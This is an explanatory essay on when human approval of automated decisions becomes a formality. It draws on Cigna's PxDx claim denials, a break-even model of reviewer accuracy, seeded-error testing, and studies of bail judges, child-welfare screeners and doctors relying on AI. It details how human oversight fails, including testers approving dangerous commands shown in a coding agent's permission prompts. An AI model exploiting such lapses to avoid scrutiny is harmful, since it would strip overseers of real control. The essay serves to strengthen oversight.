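# When human approval of AI decisions becomes a formality

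## What human approval of an AI decision is meant to achieve

An automated system is usually said to have a "human in the loop" when its proposals take effect only after a person approves them. Insurers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use this arrangement, and some laws require it for decisions that affect a person's health, money or liberty. The system is meant to make the process faster, and the person is meant to apply judgement. But people can keep approving proposals long after their approval has stopped improving any decisions. Even then, the approval attaches a person's name to the outcome and lets the organisation say that a human decided. A claims process at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, is an unusually well documented example, partly because journalists obtained internal records and partly because the company is defending the process in court.

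### Cigna's PxDx reviews

American health insurers can refuse to pay for a test or treatment that they judge not "medically necessary". In many states a company doctor must review the claim before the insurer refuses it on those grounds, and California reserves the decision for a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes how Cigna's doctors, called medical directors, handled one group of claims. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take roughly one working week at the average pace. Spending a minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a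 full year's work. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit," and said that fifty claims took ten seconds.

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. According to ProPublica, a team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings, drew up a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which the company will cover them. Software compares each bill with the list. If the diagnosis does not match, the software flags the bill for denial, and a medical director signs the denial electronically in a batch with others. Muney told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the design, saying that the list picked out claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that reading each one by hand would have required many more doctors.

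Cigna disputes much of this. In a July press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds up payment for common and fairly cheap procedures. In an undated statement, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna added that the process covers about 50 tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it reviews are paid automatically, and that its denials are less than 1% of the company's total claims. Cigna says nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by the patients and the company, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offered no other figure there.

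It matters little here whether code-matching software counts as AI, because the review step works the same way whatever produces the proposal. Any doctor could have followed how PxDx reached its result, so difficulty understanding the software cannot explain why the reviews were so fast.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide questions of medical necessity, and Cigna argued that medical directors did so because they used its review process. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court held that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm make the decision while a medical director merely "pushes the button". It added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight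 for the algorithm". At this stage, a court takes the plaintiffs' account of the facts as true, so it has ruled on how to read the plan but has not yet decided what the doctors actually did.

The court dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims, because Cigna produced evidence that their bills had never gone through PxDx and they produced none to the contrary. Two claims survived, one for breach of Cigna's fiduciary duty to run the plan in its members' interest and one under California's unfair competition law. In its *Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint*, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

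By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides were sharing witness depositions with a parallel suit in Connecticut, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported on 30 October that Cigna plan members had asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. The report appears to concern this case, since the court matches and the plaintiffs' brief was due on 29 October under the proposed timetable. An existing scheduling order sets trial for 30 November 2027.

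### One claim, step by step

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with a Cigna plan, had persistent bone pain. In the autumn of 2021, his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test. ProPublica followed the bill through the process, showing what a review step consists of.

The bill for a test like this reaches Cigna with a procedure code and a diagnosis code. Cigna states that more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test. Van Terheyden's was evidently not one of them, and the software proposed a denial. The proposal then went to the reviewer, in this case a medical director. The reviewer is the person whose approval the process requires, whatever their job title. Cigna was the deployer, the organisation that uses an automated system in its own decisions. It also designed PxDx, though deployers often buy their systems from a separate developer.

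Accounts partly differ on what Cigna's medical directors saw when they reviewed claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records, and two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even the patient's race and gender. Cigna's lawyers say a director had the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" from the claim. Neither side says the directors saw the patient's medical file.

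The reviewer could approve the denial or override it by rejecting or changing what the system had proposed. Cigna maintains that this choice was real, and told the court that its doctors could approve or deny the claims. The step produced a letter to van Terheyden and a monthly scorecard. The letter, which carried a medical director's signature, refused payment on the grounds that the test was not medically necessary. The scorecard was a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each director had cleared. The number of overrides would be far more informative about the reviews than the number of cases, but neither Cigna's public statement nor its summary of its defence includes it.

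Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying the patient's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Such a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Van Terheyden then went to a reviewer independent of Cigna, who read his medical record and found the test necessary. Cigna paid more than seven months after the blood test. In an internal document, the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

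All of this is human in the loop, at least on paper: a claim waits until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so a claim goes through if the person does nothing. The claims that PxDx pays automatically would fit this second arrangement if somebody at Cigna were monitoring the payments and could stop them. Otherwise, no human is involved in the process. Signing in batches makes the first arrangement more like the second. When one click releases fifty denials, stopping any single one takes deliberate effort, much as it would for someone watching a system that runs on its own.

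### Four reasons to ask for a person's approval

Human approval is usually meant to catch errors. To do that, the reviewer has to verify that the proposal is correct, which takes time, evidence besides the proposal itself, and a willingness to disagree. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence, weakens that willingness. A medical director who sees only two codes and a coverage policy can do little except repeat the comparison the software has just made, and software is better at comparing codes than a doctor on the fiftieth claim. The mistakes worth catching, such as a wrong diagnosis entered by the clinic or a condition missing from the policy's list, aren't visible from the codes.

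A reviewer can also add context. Here the system may have handled its inputs perfectly well, and the trouble is that the inputs omit something that matters, such as van Terheyden's bone pain and his doctor's reasons for suspecting a deficiency. More information does not suffice, though. The second Cigna doctor cited van Terheyden's records and still refused, on a criterion that a first-time patient could hardly meet. Someone who adds context needs the authority to let it count, and the outside reviewer had that. (The outside reviewer also had the result of the blood test, which had confirmed the deficiency, so the reversal is weaker evidence than it seems about how the claim should have looked beforehand.)

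Human approval can also give people a hearing. Someone who loses out from a decision may want to put their case to a person who can understand it, respond, and change the outcome. This has some worth even if the answer stays the same. Van Terheyden complained to ProPublica of a decision "second-guessed by someone with no knowledge of me", which is a complaint about treatment as much as about accuracy. Cigna's best argument for its medical directors is that they are available to discuss a denial with the treating doctor. It says that Medicare, the federal insurance programme, refuses wrongly coded bills without offering any such conversation. Cigna's discussions are a kind of hearing, but they come after the denial and are with the patient's doctor, not the patient.

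Finally, approval names someone who answers for the result. That person gives authorisation, which means permitting a proposal to take effect, whether or not anyone has checked that it is correct. Authorisation can be valuable because a doctor who expects to defend a denial has a reason to read the claim first, and a patient who sees a name on the letter knows whom to ask. But it requires only a signature, and medical directors have signed denials in 1.2 seconds per claim.

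The other three purposes require the reviewer to spend minutes on each case and to have information from outside the system. A review can therefore catch no errors and still put a name on every decision, and an organisation that checks only whether each denial has a doctor's signature will not notice the problem. According to ProPublica, Cigna's scorecards measured how fast directors cleared their cases. A director who took the time to read a file would have scored worse.

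### When approval becomes ceremonial

Ceremonial approval is a required human approval that almost never improves the outcome but still names a person as responsible. An arrangement must meet both conditions to count as ceremonial.

One test of human approval is whether outcomes would be worse without it. The comparison has to cover many cases, since any reviewer catches something eventually. A reviewer who overrides good proposals as often as bad ones changes many outcomes without improving them overall. The comparison also has to keep everything else the same, including the organisation's permission to act. Otherwise it confuses the reviewer's effect with the effect of requiring a reviewer, which Cigna's history suggests was once considerable.

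Before PxDx, a nurse and then a medical director looked at a claim before Cigna denied it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying small bills was cheaper. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file, and its officials considered adding the test to the PxDx list. They estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than the old procedure could cost. Requiring a doctor to look at each claim before denying it had therefore protected patients with small bills because it was expensive, whether or not the doctors were good at spotting mistakes. PxDx removed that protection by reducing the doctor's part to a click. After Cigna added the test, the list determined which of these claims were denied.

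If ProPublica's account is right, PxDx approval easily meets this test for a formality, because removing the signatures would not have changed the denials. Cigna says its directors approved a denial only if they agreed with it, in which case approval might not meet the test. A record of overrides, and of whether they were right, would do much to show whether approval was a formality.

The other test is whether the reviewer is still held responsible, meaning that the process presents them as the decision-maker, even if another party ends up paying. The PxDx process meets this test because the medical director signs the letter and the plan names a medical director as the one who decides, although the patients in California sued Cigna and none of its doctors.

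Two other arrangements can be mistaken for ceremonial approval. The first has no reviewer. When PxDx pays a claim automatically, no doctor signs anything, and the company can blame only itself if the payment is wrong. Full automation may be a bad idea for a given decision, but it does not give anyone the impression that a doctor has considered their case.

Some reviewers rarely object because the system is rarely wrong. Cigna's defence relies on this explanation, which is hard to distinguish from ceremonial approval. If the PxDx list correctly identifies claims that the plans do not cover, a conscientious doctor with unlimited time would also sign nearly every denial, and a tiny override rate would be no cause for alarm. Conscientious and ceremonial reviewers behave differently only on claims the system gets wrong, because only the conscientious reviewer stops those denials. If the outside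 reviewer was right, Van Terheyden's was such a claim, and a medical director signed the denial. We can't tell from one claim how many others there were. Somebody would have to establish the right answer for a large sample of claims, independently of both the software and the doctors who signed.

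## Whether review improves decisions, and how to measure it

If the right answers were known for a large sample of Cigna's claims, researchers could tell whether the doctors' review had improved the decisions by comparing how many of the software's mistakes the doctors corrected with how many of its correct results they overturned. An accurate system produces far more correct results than mistakes, so even reviewers who rarely overturn a correct result can introduce more errors than they fix.

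### The break-even condition

Take decisions with only two possible answers, such as paying or denying a claim, so that overturning a wrong answer always gives the right one. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Without a reviewer, the system gets a share 1 − e of cases right. The reviewer adds e·c to that share by correcting errors and takes away (1 − e)·w by overturning correct outputs:

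change in accuracy = e·c − (1 − e)·w

Review therefore helps only if c/w exceeds (1 − e)/e, which is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. (A reviewer who never overturns a correct output helps by catching any errors.) If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. At an error rate of 2%, the threshold is 49, and at 1% it is 99.

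A system that is wrong 2% of the time makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions and gets the other 9,800 right. A reviewer who corrects 12% of the errors fixes 24 of them. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions, they add 98 new errors. The total rises from 200 to 274, and accuracy falls from 98% to about 97.3%. A manager who saw 122 overrides in the log might well conclude that the reviewer was paying attention, but only 24 of those overrides, about one in five, were right. For yes/no decisions, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

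The table compares systems of different quality, all checked by the same reviewer (c = 12%, w = 1%). Each row covers 10,000 decisions.

| System's error rate | c/w needed to break even | Errors corrected | Errors created | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 240 | 80 | −160 |
| 10% | 9 | 120 | 90 | −30 |
| 2% | 49 | 24 | 98 | +74 |
| 1% | 99 | 12 | 99 | +87 |

This reviewer breaks even at an error rate of about 7.7%. If an upgrade takes the system's error rate below that, a reviewer who used to improve accuracy can start to reduce it without behaving any differently. In practice c and w would probably change too, since the errors that remain after an upgrade may be the hardest to spot. At an error rate of 2%, even a reviewer who catches every error lowers accuracy if they also overturn more than about 2% of the correct outputs.

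A ceremonial reviewer who approves every decision changes none of them, so c and w are both zero. By this count, the active reviewer in the example does worse than the ceremonial one.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, which is often wrong. In the example, review prevents 24 system errors but introduces 98 wrong overrides, so it reduces total harm only if a missed error is more than about four times (98/24) as harmful as a wrong override. If a missed error means an untreated tumour and a wrong override means an unnecessary second scan, the missed error is easily more than four times as harmful, and the organisation should keep the reviewer even though review lowers accuracy.

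The ratio is harder to judge for a claim like Nick van Terheyden's. A missed error leaves the patient with a $350 bill that Cigna should have paid, and a wrong override makes Cigna pay $350 it did not owe. The sums are equal, so the case for review depends on how much worse the loss is for a patient than for Cigna. Someone might reasonably say four times worse or more, but they should choose a figure before counting the errors, because almost any result looks acceptable under some set of weights.

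The benefit of review also has to be weighed against the reviewer's time. At one minute per case, 10,000 reviews take about 167 hours, or roughly seven hours for each of the 24 errors corrected.

### Finding out what a reviewer catches

The most direct way to measure c is with seeded errors. The tester takes cases whose right answer is known, replaces the system's output with a wrong one, mixes them into the normal queue, and records how many errors reviewers catch. The tester must also intercept any approved seeded case before it affects a real person. If reviewers catch 24 of 200 seeded errors, the estimate of c is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 17%. A small test is nearly useless because catching 2 of 20, for example, gives an interval of roughly 3 to 30%.

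Planting errors measures only how well reviewers catch errors like the ones planted. If those are crude, reviewers will seem better at catching errors than they are. Planting too many can have a similar effect, because reviewers who keep finding errors may start looking for them. Adding 200 errors to 10,000 cases would double the error rate of a system that is wrong 2% of the time. Some planted errors can also expose a fault in the review process. For example, a Cigna medical director without the patient's file could not catch a planted wrong diagnosis code, however diligent.

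To estimate w, which seeded errors can't measure, the tester has to take cases in which the system is known to be right and count how many the reviewer overturns. Ten overturned out of 1,000 gives an estimate of 1%, with an interval of about 0.5 to 1.8%. Together the two tests can settle whether review improves decisions, even though neither is very precise. At the ends of the intervals most favorable to the reviewer, c is about 17% and w about 0.5%, and the ratio of c to w is about 32, below the 49 that the system in the example requires.

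Where nobody knows the right answers in advance, an organisation can collect blind second decisions, in which another qualified person judges the same case without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's answer. The second decision should be blind because recommendations change what people decide. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. A second reviewer who saw the recommendation would be influenced in the same way, so agreement between the two reviewers would look like evidence that the decision was right even if both had just followed the system.

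Blind reviewers also make mistakes, and when the system is accurate, those mistakes cause most of the disagreements. Suppose the second reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the system. Over the same 10,000 cases, the reviewer will disagree with the system 1,160 times, and the system will be wrong in only 180 of them. Someone, ideally a panel with more time and evidence, therefore still has to decide who was right in each disagreement.

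Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right, as when a borrower repays a loan or defaults. But the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Appeal results are also incomplete. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so the reversals would provide little evidence about the denials of the other 95%.

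Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, but also the weakest. A very short time can show that a reviewer didn't check the case, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer can also spend ten minutes on a file and miss the error. Time is more useful when some cases contain planted errors. Reviewers who spend no longer on those cases than on sound ones have probably not noticed anything odd.

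### Checking for a stop button

Regulators now have to decide how much of this testing to demand. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

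The checklist takes little effort, and its items come almost directly from the text of the law, but none of them measures c or w. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 mapping of the Act's requirements to technical checks, includes an item to confirm that a human operator can take control of the system at any time. Cigna's PxDx process would probably pass an equivalent test, because Cigna says its doctors could approve or deny every claim.

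Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that testing overseers directly is demanding. It requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, the results may not apply to other workplaces, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests after the software or staff change. They suggest combining tests with a checklist, and testing overseers where the checklist leaves doubt. That seems a sensible way to limit testing, but a review that is only a formality could have good paperwork, so the checklist would leave no doubt and prompt no test. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

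Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so a tester who inserts "unfair" outputs has to choose a definition first. Even so, judging oversight by its results has some official support. In a paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor defines effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). An organisation cannot demonstrate that impact just by showing that its system has an approval button.

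### Why an override rate proves little

Many organisations already record how often reviewers override the system, but this rate combines justified and unjustified overrides. If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers override a share c of its wrong decisions and a share w of its correct ones, the override rate is e·c + (1 − e)·w. The rate on its own is therefore not enough to work out e, c and w.

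From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases.

A low override rate may mean that review was a formality, but the rate alone can't establish that. Suppose clerks overrode 100 of 10,000 profiles. If the system had assigned the wrong profile to exactly those 100 people, the clerks caught every error. If it was wrong about 2,000 people and all 100 overrides were right, they caught 5% of the errors. They may also have made some changes for reasons unrelated to accuracy. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff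 sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations.

How the clerks worked is better evidence that their approval was often a formality. Niklas writes that most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and that they feared repercussions from supervisors. In many areas, he writes, the computer made the final decision. In other offices the profile was one part of a broader assessment, a difference that a national average also hides.

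A high override rate is no more reassuring, because it mixes sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, with response bias, which is how willing the reviewer is to object. Psychologists separate the two using signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people who oversee AI. In this theory, each case gives the reviewer some impression that the output is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for wrong outputs, but some right outputs seem more suspect than some wrong ones. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a personal threshold, and response bias is where that threshold sits.

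If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, sensitivity is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. It equals z(c) − z(w), where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For the reviewer with c at 12% and w at 1%, sensitivity is about 1.15.

Suppose a manager worried about rubber-stamping tells this reviewer to speak up more. The reviewer lowers the threshold for overriding but gets no better at telling errors from correct decisions. If w rises to 5%, c rises to about 31%. In the 10,000 decisions, the reviewer now corrects 62 errors instead of 24, but creates 490 instead of 98. Overrides rise from 122 to 552, and the net number of errors added by review rises from 74 to 428. If sensitivity instead rose to 3 while w stayed at 1%, c would reach about 75%, and the reviewer would correct 150 errors while creating the same 98.

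So a push for more overrides helps only if the reviewer is too reluctant to override, given the harm each kind of mistake does. Raising sensitivity usually means changing what the reviewer sees or knows. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. One experiment varied what participants learned before the task, and the other varied how the screen presented the information. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors.

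### When the system is better than the reviewer

The broadest evidence on how often people clear the break-even threshold comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to a reviewer's position.

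Hedges' g is the gap between two average results divided by their typical spread. By this measure, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39. Whether the combination looks better or worse therefore depends on the comparison. A hospital that finds its doctors do better with the software than without it still doesn't know whether they improve on the software alone, which is what a required approval assumes.

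The average also combines two opposite results, and the difference between them matters more for review. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, scoring 0.46 higher than people alone, but when the AI alone was better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To raise the AI's accuracy from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

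Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the signal-detection account because the bird classifiers had the sensitivity that the hotel-review judges lacked. Two popular aids, explanations of the AI's output and statements of its confidence, made no significant difference on average.

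The results varied greatly between experiments, and many of the participants were online workers or students with little at stake. The experiments also predate today's models. If the pattern still holds, people will now get in the way on many tasks where they used to help, because the systems have become more accurate.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

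Those overrides are hard to check because when a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved if released. Depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about everyone detained, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The researchers narrowed this down by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random within a shift. Since the judges faced similar defendants, outcomes among those released by the most lenient judges provide information about people whom the stricter ones detained. If a judge released nearly everyone below a given risk score, the misconduct rate among those released was roughly the rate for the whole group. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released,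 and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for many risk scores, and then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. They kept the share the same because a judge who merely prefers to release more people will override often without being any worse at ranking risks.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The 2025 journal version has the same main figures.

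The researchers could judge the decisions by misconduct alone because the law told judges in this court to consider nothing else, though some judges may have had other aims, such as mercy towards a particular defendant. The researchers also found similar results when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests, or only violent offences, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. The comparison still depends on extending those lines correctly. It also comes from a setting where the outcome is easy to define, and many of the decisions that organisations hand to reviewers have no such agreed measure.

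*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that the same judges, when facing re-election, became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal. Public scrutiny changed how willing they were to disagree with the recommendation, but misconduct barely changed, so there was little sign that scrutiny made them better at judging when to disagree.

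### When the reviewer knows something the system does not

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, but their override rates would not have identified them, because they overrode it about as often as the others did, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not use, such as a defendant's mental health or the pretrial officer's notes on the case. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

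The weaker judges had such information too, but used it poorly. They put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on the aggravating factors that officers had flagged. They also overreacted to news. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not detectably fall.

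Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made better use of their discretion, in what was close to an accidental seeded-error test. The screeners answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" flag, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. For some time a fault gave the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values, so some of the scores shown were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, an analysis of 11,802 referrals, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

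The screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher, against about 30% of the rest. Cases that should have carried the mandatory flag went to investigation at about the same rate whatever number appeared on the screen, even when the risk score behind the flag was more than 12 points too low. Follow-up visits supported their judgement. Among the investigated cases in that same band, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low, and for 15% of the others. (Nobody visited the families whose cases the screeners dropped, so the missing-outcomes problem applies here as well.)

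The screeners did less well with scores that were too high, and caught them mainly in the top band. They investigated 66% of all cases that showed a mandatory flag, and 57% of those where the flag was a mistake. Some of their decisions not to investigate the other flagged cases were surely sound, because a screener may properly consider recent investigations or what the caller said. Still, the gap is modest, and this comparison alone would give a much worse impression of the screeners.

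In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differed from the score the tool should have produced. The screeners protected families from a broken tool, which is valuable because software does break. The study doesn't show whether they would improve on a working one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions, but they suggest why the screeners succeeded. The screeners had heard the call and could open the original records, which were still correct when the tool's copies were wrong. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score, which new recruits might not. Cigna's medical directors had no evidence comparable to the calls and original records.

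Separate evidence also matters in radiology. Angelova and colleagues cite Agarwal and others (2023), who found that giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make their decisions more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the case. Reviewers are most likely to improve decisions when they have evidence the system lacks, are skilled enough to weigh it, and review a system that makes enough mistakes for them to correct more errors than they introduce. A system may be very accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes in one recognisable type of case. The relevant e is then the error rate within that type, and a reviewer who would make decisions worse across the whole caseload could improve them in those cases.

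Capable reviewers are hard to identify. The bail study had about 610 cases per judge, but its estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably who was good. An employer relying on ordinary outcomes would usually have less evidence. Seeded cases could identify capable reviewers sooner, if someone can establish the right answers.

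## Why reviewers come to accept whatever the system proposes

A seeded-error test measures how well someone reviews at the time of the test. The same person may catch far fewer errors a few months later, even with the same knowledge and system, because people tend to check less as they get used to a system that is usually right.

Suppose an insurer's system gets 2% of claims wrong, and a new reviewer receives 50 of its proposals a day. At first she opens the file behind each one and finds about one error a day. After a few weeks she reasonably concludes that the system is good, and she starts to skim the claims that look routine. She now misses some errors, which look to her like correct claims. Once she opens only one file in ten, she finds an error about every two working weeks. The system seems to her to have improved, though its error rate is the same, so she trusts it more and opens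 even fewer files. Complaints could correct her impression, but only if people make them and someone tells her.

Researchers who study how people work with machines call this drop in checking "complacency." It overlaps with automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation and later found in doctors who use decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

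Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it acts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

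Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automated check, and the testers were not risking their own code. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of habit, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Even so, one would expect such a fall if a run of harmless requests makes people stop reading.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

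People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Inattention may explain some of it, but even a fully alert reviewer would have reason to behave this way.

Signal detection theory shows why. Suppose the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a missed error and a wrong override as equally bad. The best threshold for objecting then lies this far above the centre of the curve for correct outputs, in standard deviations:

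best threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − e)/e)/d

Here e is the system's error rate, d is the reviewer's sensitivity, and ln is the natural logarithm. As errors get rarer, the second term grows and the threshold rises. The table shows the result for a sensitivity of 1.15, as in the earlier example.

| System's error rate | Errors the reviewer catches | Correct outputs the reviewer overturns |
|---|---|---|
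| 50% | 72% | 28% |
| 20% | 26% | 4% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

At an error rate of 2%, this reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by approving nearly everything, and catches only about one in 400 errors. If a missed error is four times as harmful as a wrong override, the best threshold for overriding is lower, but the reviewer still catches only about 5% of errors. Real reviewers don't calculate thresholds, but they may well notice how often their suspicions turn out to be unfounded, as most will be with a system this accurate.

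Rare errors also make checking a poor use of the reviewer's time. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI systems become more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them. If a proper check takes five minutes and the system is wrong 2% of the time, a diligent reviewer encounters an error about once every four hours. At an error rate of 0.2%, that becomes about once every 42 hours. An employer who paid reviewers only for the errors they caught would have to offer more than a week's wages for each one. For most of that week, the diligent reviewer would have the same results as a colleague who checked nothing.

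### Doctors working with an AI that gets worse

Reviewers who examine each case can still defer to the system. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They described their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 resident doctors, who still work under supervision, and 11 experienced physicians.

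Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, with an AI's recommendation to help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

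The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI gave the wrong answer to every yes/no question, so the participants agreed with it whenever they were wrong, which was in 42% of cases. They would have got some of those cases wrong without it. In the first block, when the AI was good, the participants did worse than it did. In the other three, when it was bad, they did better than the AI but worse than participants who judged without it, so using it lowered their accuracy.

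Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Some participants must therefore have rejected wrong recommendations without concluding that the system had broken down. In a hospital, a doctor who did this might protect the patient at hand but would have no reason to warn anyone else.

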